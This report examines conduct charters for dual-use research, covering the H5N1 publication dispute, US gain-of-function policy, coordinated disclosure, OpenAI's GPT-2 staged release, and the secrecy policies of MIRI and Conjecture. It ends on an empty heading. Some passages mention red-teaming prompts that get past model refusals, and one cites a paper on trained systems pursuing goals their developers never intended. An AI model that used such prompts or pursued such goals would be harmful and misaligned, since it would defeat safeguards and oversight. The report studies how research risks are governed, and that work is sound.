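# Research conduct charters for dual-use work in AI safety: what they limit and whom they bind

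## What dual-use research is and what a conduct charter does

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term comes from export control, where officials applied it to goods with both civilian and military uses, and European Union law still defines dual-use items roughly this way. Research ethicists have since broadened the term. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) compares four definitions. Under the one closest to how AI researchers talk, a result is dual-use if someone could use it for a good purpose and someone else for a bad one. His AI example is a pattern-recognition algorithm that could identify targets for a weapon or, after some adaptation, find cancer cells.

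Hähnel notes that if intention alone determines what counts as dual-use, virtually any object qualifies. People who write rules therefore look for a narrower class of work, where the possible harm is severe and the research makes it noticeably more likely.

The standard example from biology dates from 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Health agencies learned from the results which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, but the results also amounted to partial directions for making a more contagious virus. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after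 seeing revised manuscripts, the board voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and the journals published both.

The board was worried about an information hazard, called an "infohazard" on the forums where many AI safety researchers write. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk arising from the spread or potential spread of true information that causes harm or helps someone cause it. One subtype is a data hazard, which lies in specific data. *Types of information hazards*, a forum summary of the typology, gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create the risk, even without detailed data. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to facts that are already public. Idea and attention hazards complicate secrecy, because a laboratory that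 announces it is withholding a dangerous method also reveals that the method exists.

### How AI safety research becomes dual-use

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, and it can go wrong in three ways.

AI safety research can reveal how to misuse a model. Researchers look for prompts that get past a model's refusals so that the developer can fix the weakness, but a write-up detailed enough for another laboratory to reproduce the work could also help someone get the assistance the model is meant to refuse. Tests of whether a model knows how to make a weapon pose a similar problem because the answer key contains dangerous information.

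Testing an AI model can reveal a weakness in another system. To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators may ask it to break into software, attack an encryption scheme or design a biological agent. If the model succeeds, the evaluators have found a real weakness, which may put people at risk who have never used the model.

Safety research can also make models more capable. Work aimed at making AI systems more able is called capabilities research, as distinct from safety research, but a single method can do both. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, showed how to train a system from people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the technique to build ChatGPT. People disagree about how much that sped up the whole industry. Competitors can cause this kind of harm without malice, just by using a published method for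 its intended purpose, so it is hard to measure the damage or settle whether the research should be withheld.

### Oversight in the life sciences

Biologists faced the publication problem first. The American rules grew out of the National Research Council's 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, commonly known as the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report proposed reviewing certain "experiments of concern". *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces what followed. An advisory board helped establish the label "dual-use research of concern", and the White House science office issued a policy on such research in 2012 and a companion policy for institutions in 2014. Guidance on enhanced pandemic pathogens came in 2017. A 2024 policy merged these and was to take effect in May 2025, but President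 Trump rescinded it that month by executive order.

Some of the people who would have had to apply the 2024 policy had already found it unclear. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists for two days. Participants supported the policy's aims but complained that it left key terms undefined, so two institutions could read the same rule in opposite ways. One said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this".

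The U.S. Government replaced it with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. The policy forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work with a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible and re-creating an extinct one. Research that only might lead to such outcomes can still get funding after an independent body reviews it. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of such work, finds most of the seven outcomes already in the Fink report and reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

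The policy binds principal investigators (the scientists who lead a project) who receive or apply for federal life-science funds, the institutions that receive such funds, and the agencies that provide them. An institution that receives any of these funds must check all its life-science research against the definitions, including privately funded projects. The policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to do the same, though it warns that not doing so may count against later applications.

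The ban's legal force comes from the terms of grants and contracts. No statute backs the ban as a whole, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) cites the policy's statement that stopping such work by every US entity would require further legislation. Violators can lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), they may also be liable under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

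In late 2026 much of this system was still being set up. The National Institutes of Health said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, that research it had already flagged would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. Agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. The old complaint about vague wording has also returned. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that such wording will complicate the rules.

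The most important exemption for AI researchers covers purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology but has not banned the use of AI in hazardous projects. Private guidance has the same gap. In *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, written with outside experts for research funders, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) asks grantees for a plan to review sensitive findings before publication but leaves AI-enabled biological design to a separate framework still in preparation.

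### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

The other model, coordinated disclosure, comes from computer security. It means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, usually with a time limit.

The practice came out of a long dispute over when to publish security holes. In the 1990s people who reported holes to software makers often heard nothing back. Some began to post full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, reasoning that embarrassment would get the holes fixed and that users deserved to know. Vendors replied that the posts helped attackers. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a response group at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a compromise. It would pass a report to the vendor and publish after 45 days, with or without a fix, except in unusual circumstances. Google's Project Zero, a team launched in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software,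 settled on a 90-day deadline. Microsoft had meanwhile pushed for the term "coordinated disclosure" in place of the older "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible.

A case from 2008 shows how the method works and how it can fail. The researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, the directory that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Attackers could have used the flaw to send people to false sites. Kaminsky told the main vendors privately, they met in March, and on 8 July they released patches together. He asked other experts not to speculate in public for a month, so that network operators had time to install the patches. Thirteen days later, a security firm's blog post revealed the details.

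The default here is the opposite of the one in the bird flu dispute. Publication is expected, and the only question is how long to wait. That suits software, where a patch can make knowledge of a flaw nearly useless, and it suits AI safety work when a model has found a flaw in someone's program. It suits the other cases less well. A developer can block a harmful prompt on its own service, but it can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Weaknesses in the human immune system can't be fixed in 90 days, and when a finding simply makes models more capable, there is no one to notify.

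### Ideals, advice and enforceable rules

Scientists have also tried to govern themselves through codes of conduct. Medicine, law and engineering had professional codes in the nineteenth century, while the physical and biological sciences put less weight on them, partly because some scientists saw their work as value-neutral. Rappert (2004), in *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, dates the surge of interest in biology to 2001. That year negotiators failed to agree on a binding instrument to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons, and someone mailed anthrax spores to American media offices and senators. The United States had rejected the instrument, and President Bush proposed measures that included a code of ethical conduct for bioscientists. Codes appealed to governments partly because they were still an option after efforts to agree on a binding rule had failed.

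Rappert sorts codes by what they can do. An aspirational code states ideals. His examples include the 1985 code of the American Society for Microbiology, which obliged members to "discourage any use of microbiology contrary to the welfare of humankind" but left the meaning of that phrase open, so microbiologists on opposite sides of a dispute about a biodefence project could both cite it. An advisory code suggests how to act. The NTI guidance is of this type. It gives funders a series of questions to consider but sets no penalty for skipping them. An enforceable code requires or forbids particular acts and belongs to a wider system that can punish a breach, as the 2026 federal policy does through funding.

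A document's title is a poor guide to its type, since a charter may contain only ideals, while people may be fired for breaking an internal policy. The enforceable type is not always the best choice. The advisory board's toolkit, NIH's *Codes of Conduct Tool Kit*, treats a code as one of several ways, along with education, to build a community of researchers who take responsibility for dual-use work.

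### The parts of a working charter

In this report, a "conduct charter" is any written statement of what an organisation's or group's researchers commit to do and not do. Such documents go by many names, including charter, policy, code, agreement and norms. Using one term for all of them has precedent. Rappert (2007) observed that "code of conduct" had become a generic phrase for several types of code. A "contributor" is anyone whose work enters the research, whether as an employee, manager, contractor, visiting fellow, volunteer or outside co-author.

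The subject is what those people do and release. Restrictions on which customers may use a finished model are a separate subject, although they often have the same motive. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in TIME, describes leading companies restricting access to their most capable models because of dual-use risks in cybersecurity and biology.

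A working charter needs eight parts. The federal policy on biology has most of them.

| Part | Question | Answer in the U.S. Government policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whose work falls under the rules? | Investigators, institutions and agencies that seek, receive or give federal life-science funds |
| Trigger | What kind of work sets them off? | Any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious |
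| Default | What happens until someone decides? | Dangerous work gets no federal money; possible cases wait for review |
| Decider | Who can say yes or no? | The investigator attests, a local committee of at least five assesses, a national body recommends, the agency decides |
| Levels of sharing | Who may see what? | No fixed levels; each project's risk plan sets its own limits |
| Exceptions | When can someone bypass or speed up the process? | Review within 30 days for declared emergencies or work critical to national security |
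| Appeal | How can a researcher contest a decision? | No route in the text |
| Sanction | What follows a breach? | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, further legal penalties |

The policy formally covers more people than it first appears to. It counts as "key personnel" anyone, paid or unpaid, who makes a substantive, measurable contribution to a project, and investigators must name these people to the funder. The main duties still fall on the lead scientist, who must halt work and report within 24 hours if the project may have crossed into the forbidden category. The policy therefore relies heavily on one person's candour. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug and others which found that principal investigators of high standing often resist safety requirements. Audits are a partial remedy, since the national body may randomly check up to a quarter of each year's "no"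 answers.

Drafters have to choose between clarity and reach when they define triggers. A list of named pathogens is easy to apply but misses whatever nobody thought to list. The 2026 policy replaces the list with a judgement of risk, based on whether experts would expect a bad outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". This test covers more research, but reasonable people will apply it differently.

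A charter's default on publication probably affects daily conduct more than any other part, because most findings never reach a formal decision. Non-disclosure by default keeps results internal unless someone decides to release them, whereas the ordinary scientific default is to publish unless someone objects. Publication review is a middle option in which someone other than the authors checks a paper, dataset or code before it leaves the organisation. The choice of reviewer matters because a manager may have commercial reasons to hold back a paper or hurry it out, which is one reason some proposals call for outside review boards.

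Research can be shared with some people and withheld from others. A need-to-know rule confines information to people whose work requires it, even among colleagues. Managed access gives sensitive data or methods to vetted outsiders, and some biologists have proposed graded levels for data on this principle. The federal policy sets no such levels, but it requires institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of research. The risk plan that binds a reviewed project can also control how its findings are shared, for instance by requiring researchers to alert a journal's publisher before they submit a manuscript. The policy only suggests that journals consider extra review. It focuses mainly on whether an experiment happens at all, while most AI charters deal with work that already exists, where the argument is about who gets to see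 it.

A right of appeal is the part of a charter that drafters most easily forget. Without one, a researcher who believes that a reviewer has buried an important safety finding can only comply, resign or leak. Some employment contracts limit even these options with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the employer and can still apply after the job ends. The problem is familiar from biology. Rappert records that at a UNESCO ethics meeting in 1999, the mathematician Michael Atiyah argued that scientists must be free to denounce their colleagues' practices without fear of reprisals, because biological weapons were so easy to hide.

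## OpenAI's Charter and MIRI's non-disclosure by default, 2018

In 2018 two AI organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area that had usually published their research openly announced that they would share less of it. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, included a sentence about publishing less in its Charter and left the details to be decided when a case came up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a smaller nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the theory of safe AI, adopted non-disclosure by default for most of its new results.

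### The Charter's sentence on publishing

OpenAI promised openness when it was founded in 2015. Kahn (2023) reports in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* that Elon Musk, one of the founders, has said he chose the name because he wanted the laboratory to publish all its research. OpenAI was more guarded in its Charter of April 2018. It wrote that it was still publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

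The Charter's sentence on publishing is a forecast and obliges no one to withhold anything. The Charter lacks most parts of a working research charter. It doesn't say what kind of result would be too dangerous to publish. It also doesn't say who decides, so the choice could fall to the author, a manager or the board. It has no levels of sharing between full publication and silence. An employee who wanted to publish a risky paper and a manager who wanted to stop it could both have cited the sentence, much as microbiologists on opposite sides of a dispute once cited their society's code.

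The Charter is more precise elsewhere. It is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI had perhaps not yet worked out what it wanted to do about publishing. That November, its policy director, Jack Clark, said OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on the Charter's sentence about publishing, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*.

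### GPT-2, the first test

The first test came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on many subjects. With the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing and called the decision an experiment.

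OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it decided to publish larger versions one at a time and study each before releasing the next, an approach called staged release, and to share the unreleased versions with selected partners in the meantime, a form of managed access.

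| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training dataset |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A tool for detecting GPT-2's text and an updated report |

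OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.

The partners were research teams at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement OpenAI drew up for such partners. A partner had to report on its research every four weeks and could not pass the model on. It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement specified a trigger, a decision-maker and a deadline, all of which the Charter lacked. But it bound outsiders, and OpenAI had published nothing as definite for its own staff.

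### What OpenAI learned about misuse and imitation

OpenAI's staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse but little sign that any of them could carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI had created a small attention hazard by explaining why it was being careful.

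The partners' results were more worrying. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the tool alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

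Watching public forums can catch amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals. The public also did not have OpenAI's full model during those nine months, so the absence of misuse is weak evidence of what an immediate release would have done.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's strategy. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI had no authority over any of these people and could only try to persuade them.

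Some laboratories imitated OpenAI's caution as well. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages, and Hugging Face, a company that builds language tools, decided not to release some of its models. But other developers had released larger language models by November, and OpenAI completed its release schedule mainly to give the field a full test case. Solaiman and colleagues had concluded by then that OpenAI could not keep the rest of its work secret for long after describing the method and releasing a smaller version, because motivated people could reproduce it.

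### The objections of 2019

Many machine learning researchers disliked the decision, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it. VentureBeat reported that some critics, including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the announcement fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before releasing the research, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse had followed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

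Other critics thought the policy would hurt researchers, who could not fully check OpenAI's results without the full model. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, debated the decision with OpenAI's researchers on the programme This Week in Machine Learning & AI. She argued, as VentureBeat reported, that withholding the model harmed students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious actors, who could rebuild it from the published paper. The replications supported much of her argument about malicious actors. Solaiman and colleagues partly conceded her point about resources, warning that private sharing of models should not put researchers with little computing power at an excessive disadvantage.

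OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, went further, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released. Some critics were less certain than the dispute's tone suggests. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) but said he was not ready to claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

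Of the defences offered, Clark's depended least on GPT-2 being dangerous. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them if none existed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as still a recommended tactic, but adds a case in which it failed. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

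### GPT-4 and the second reason for secrecy

In 2019, OpenAI described how it had built GPT-2 but withheld the full model. In March 2023, it began selling access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these reasons against the scientific value of openness.

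The Charter's sentence on publishing mentions safety and security but not competition, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn was the main reason for the secrecy. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models were capable enough to do serious harm. He ranked the reasons the same way in an interview with The Verge, which The Algorithmic Bridge quotes, and said OpenAI had been wrong to favour open-sourcing its AI.

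Both motives can lead to the same omission. Hiding a training method doesn't stop customers from misusing the finished model, but it may slow other developers. That could make the world safer if the others are less careful, and it helps OpenAI commercially either way. The Charter gives some support for guarding a lead, since it says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how society handles it. Because the Charter doesn't specify when to withhold research or who decides, no outsider could show that the GPT-4 omissions broke it, and no employee could show that it required them.

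OpenAI has since formed a board committee that can delay a major release until its safety concerns are resolved. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described this committee, formed in May 2024, and a Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The update describes no role for either body in deciding which research papers to publish.

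### The Charter in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI's website still carried the Charter's 2018 wording, including the sentence on publishing. In a newer statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, but says nothing about publishing research. He calls the worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. He also promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change.

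Press coverage has sometimes treated separate changes as one. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares Altman's principles with the Charter and finds them more personal and more political, but Altman did not announce that they replaced it. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in OpenAI's latest tax filing no longer included the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier filing. The Charter's one-sentence mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, never contained the word.

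OpenAI still publishes a good deal, but selectively. In August 2026, its research page listed new results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and an automated system for finding weaknesses in its models. OpenAI has also published architectural details of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, although it left out such details for GPT-4. The Charter's 2018 forecast has roughly come true, though commercial rivalry mattered at least as much as safety in the best-documented case.

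### MIRI changes its default

Since 2014, MIRI had published mathematical work on how an AI system should reason about itself and the world it is part of. Around 2017 it added a programme that involved writing software. One aim was to find a new foundation for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for better answers. MIRI wanted a foundation that people could understand and direct from the start, unlike the methods used to train today's neural networks.

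In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director and several colleagues announced that most research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default" (Soares, 2018). Results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release", usually because someone expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI still published some work, including several new posts on decision theory and on keeping AI systems correctable, which it listed in its newsletter that month (MIRI, 2018). Axios nevertheless called MIRI the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings because of worries about human-level AI.

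In his argument about dangerous information, Soares compared MIRI's insights to interval arithmetic and to probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, he wrote, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Insights like probability theory might help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Since it can take years to see where an idea leads, Soares favoured delaying disclosure, possibly for a very long time.

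The argument for secrecy depends on how soon AGI arrives and by what route. Soares acknowledged that if existing deep learning methods were close to AGI, MIRI's abstract work would have little time to affect capabilities, so the danger of publishing it would matter less. His colleagues disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Deep learning has since advanced very far without MIRI's alternative, which weakens the argument, though he could not have relied on that in 2018.

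Much of Soares's case would apply even to harmless research. He wanted to make progress quickly and thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took too much time. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same insights in a few equations. Soares argued that other scientists lost little by waiting for Maxwell, and that few AI researchers were using MIRI's published theories.

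He also argued on psychological grounds that researchers should not have "walls within their own heads". Someone who expects to publish every idea has to consider its dangers before mentioning it to a colleague. According to Soares, MIRI's researchers had started to flinch away from whole areas of thought for this reason. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely in closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy delayed the safety check until an idea was to be shared with the public. The evidence was the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's, and he did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings.

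### How MIRI's researchers could still publish

The announcement did not name a person or committee to make the "explicit decision". A MIRI staff member wrote in a forum comment that if everyone involved in a line of research thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. The policy, the commenter said, was meant to remove the pressure to decide too early, not to override what researchers concluded after careful thought. The commenter also worried that people would often persuade themselves a result was obviously safe, because careers in machine learning reward publication, and said MIRI wanted them to feel comfortable choosing not to publish.

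This differs a little from Soares's description of the closed retreats, where ideas would get out only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Under both accounts, every participant has something close to a veto. That protects a cautious researcher, but a researcher who thinks colleagues are withholding an important safety result has no obvious recourse. MIRI did not publish an appeal procedure, a timetable for reviewing old secrets, or graded levels of secrecy like the three that the AI company Conjecture later adopted.

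Soares suggested that MIRI could later decide case by case whether to share a finding with the public, with other closed safety groups, or only with groups that took security seriously. He acknowledged that delay would give others less time to build on the work and that they might waste effort rediscovering it.

Papers continued to come out. In 2019, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Evan Hubinger and others, a widely read paper on how a trained system might pursue goals its developers never intended.

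### The costs, and what became of the policy

Soares listed the drawbacks he expected and called them substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and to judge them by working with them. It would get less feedback from visitors and remote scholars, and outsiders would benefit less from its insights. Donors would struggle to tell whether the work was worth supporting. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships.

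His replies were uneven. On recruitment, he pointed to workshops, internships and a retraining programme for programmers. He was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers, because he thought few of them were using MIRI's work. He did regret losing collaborators who shared MIRI's interests, and he invited them to get in touch or join. He wrote that MIRI would probably bear the remaining drawbacks "in full". It could do this because money was less scarce than before and because it had decided to leave outreach to others.

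Some outsiders thought the harm to their own work was more serious than that. Several years later, independent safety researchers worried on the forums that secrecy at MIRI and at the large AI companies left them repeating finished work or studying outdated systems. One suggestion was a shared private space that outsiders could enter if they accepted limits on what they published, though each new member would add to the risk of a leak.

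Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, wrote in 2021 that many of her colleagues had been working on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. She wrote that MIRI had told researchers not to ask one another what they were doing, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Her account covers the period before the announcement, so it may not describe how the 2018 policy worked. But it conflicts with the benefit Soares hoped for, since people who can't ask about each other's work have little chance to share ideas freely.

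The policy seems to have faded along with the research it protected. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. From late 2021 MIRI published long debates between its staff and other researchers, and in January 2024 it said that policy work and public communication would probably take priority over research. Clark told Axios when the policy was new that it would at least generate data about what happens when a research group goes quiet. It has generated little, because MIRI has released little of the secret work. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy kept something dangerous from spreading, delayed something useful, or made no difference.

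## Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

MIRI explained at length why it kept its research secret but wrote little about how it did so from day to day. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its procedure in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (29 July 2022), which reproduces the company's document clause by clause except for the section on computer security. The policy is the most detailed public example of a charter governing what AI safety researchers may tell one another.

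Conjecture began work in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had reconsidered publishing his copy of GPT-2 when he was a student. He had since seen at EleutherAI, an open collective, how hard it was to contain a risky finding. Like MIRI, Conjecture chose non-disclosure by default. Leahy said at the launch that the aim was to make people share information deliberately, because nobody can take it back.

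Conjecture said it posted the policy so that outsiders could hold the company to it, organisations that adopted similar rules could talk to it more freely, and readers could suggest improvements. Several well-known safety researchers, including MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, had commented on the draft, and the reviewers disagreed about some of it.

### Why trust does not scale

Conjecture's case for formal rules starts with the chance that everyone at a company keeps its secrets. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all of them, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. It is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Conjecture concluded that anything it told the whole company would leak.

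The calculation assumes that people leak independently and that any leak fully exposes the secret. Neither assumption is quite true, since one person's carelessness can encourage another's, and many leaks stop with a single friend. The argument for small groups still holds. If each person is again 95% reliable, three people will keep a secret about 86% of the time.

Conjecture also described the drawbacks of secrecy. It wrote that most ideas are not solutions to anything and are useful only because they prompt other people's thinking. Managers also need to know who is doing what so that teams don't duplicate work. Secrets become harder to keep as they grow older and more numerous, so Conjecture labeled whole projects and code repositories where it could, and seldom single ideas. It accepted that this would keep some harmless material secret along with the dangerous material.

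### What the policy covers

The policy applies to employees, interns and collaborators, and covers only information that could directly speed up the arrival of AGI. The first three of its five examples are code, a technique, or a specific theory that makes it faster to train neural networks. The other two are attention hazards. Staff should not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used a published technique to speed up training, or even that it is interested in doing so, because that could draw attention to the technique.

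The policy covers much less than dual-use research as a whole. It would not cover a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon unless the prompt was also relevant to capabilities. Conjecture wrote that it should explicitly extend the policy's scope if it later wanted to hide other kinds of information. It also ruled out using the policy to hide things that were merely embarrassing. This rule is a useful safeguard against mixed motives like those behind OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, but outsiders cannot check whether Conjecture followed it.

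One forum reader complained that the document described a process but didn't help anyone decide whether a given idea was dangerous. Apart from the five examples, the policy does leave that judgement to the people running each project.

### Secret, private and public

| Level | Who may know | How they may share it | What it takes to relax the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, who may include outsiders | Only with others on the list | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
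| Private | Groups on a written list, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Only with members of those groups, and never in a paper or forum post | Every project member agrees to make it public, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Freely, but with discretion | Does not apply |

The project leader and the "appointed infohazard coordinator" decide how to label a new project. Leahy, who holds the coordinator post, has access to every secret and private project, helps set standards and settles doubtful cases. The two discuss what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should. If they choose secret or private, they list the people or groups who may know about the project in an access document and move any written material to a restricted folder.

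The procedure favours secrecy. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as secret. Conjecture wanted staff to use the private level sparingly, because it is unclear exactly who belongs to a group and nobody has time to record every conversation.

Anyone may also propose a stricter label for an existing project, but they have to make the case to the project leader or the coordinator. Conjecture advised caution because trying to hide something already in circulation can make people curious about it. If the company reclassifies a private project as secret, it should where possible contact everyone who already knows, ask them to read the policy, and add their names to the list.

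### Need-to-know and meta-honesty

A need-to-know rule applies even among colleagues. Researchers may say only that they work on secret projects. Ideally, people who don't need the information don't learn how many secret projects exist, who works on them or what they are about. By default, members of secret and private projects talk in person and avoid writing things down.

Conjecture paired this with a duty it called "meta-honesty". Staff need not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should say that they are following a policy of withholding certain information, and explain why.

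The non-binding advice that accompanies the policy is in tension with this duty, because it recommends that staff usually avoid implying that an infohazard exists and steer the conversation to other work. A researcher can comply with both by following the advice until someone asks outright, but may leave a listener with a false impression before that. Conjecture was still more open than MIRI, where, by Jessica Taylor's account, researchers were not even supposed to ask.

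Conjecture expected the separation to be hard on its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with co-workers, largely by talking about their projects. The company wrote that it should by default avoid employing people who found secrets difficult, but it also recognised that stressed or isolated people are more likely to talk. It considered two measures but promised neither. One was to give everyone some open work, and the other was to add a trusted friend to a secret project and tell them only its outline.

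### One finding, step by step

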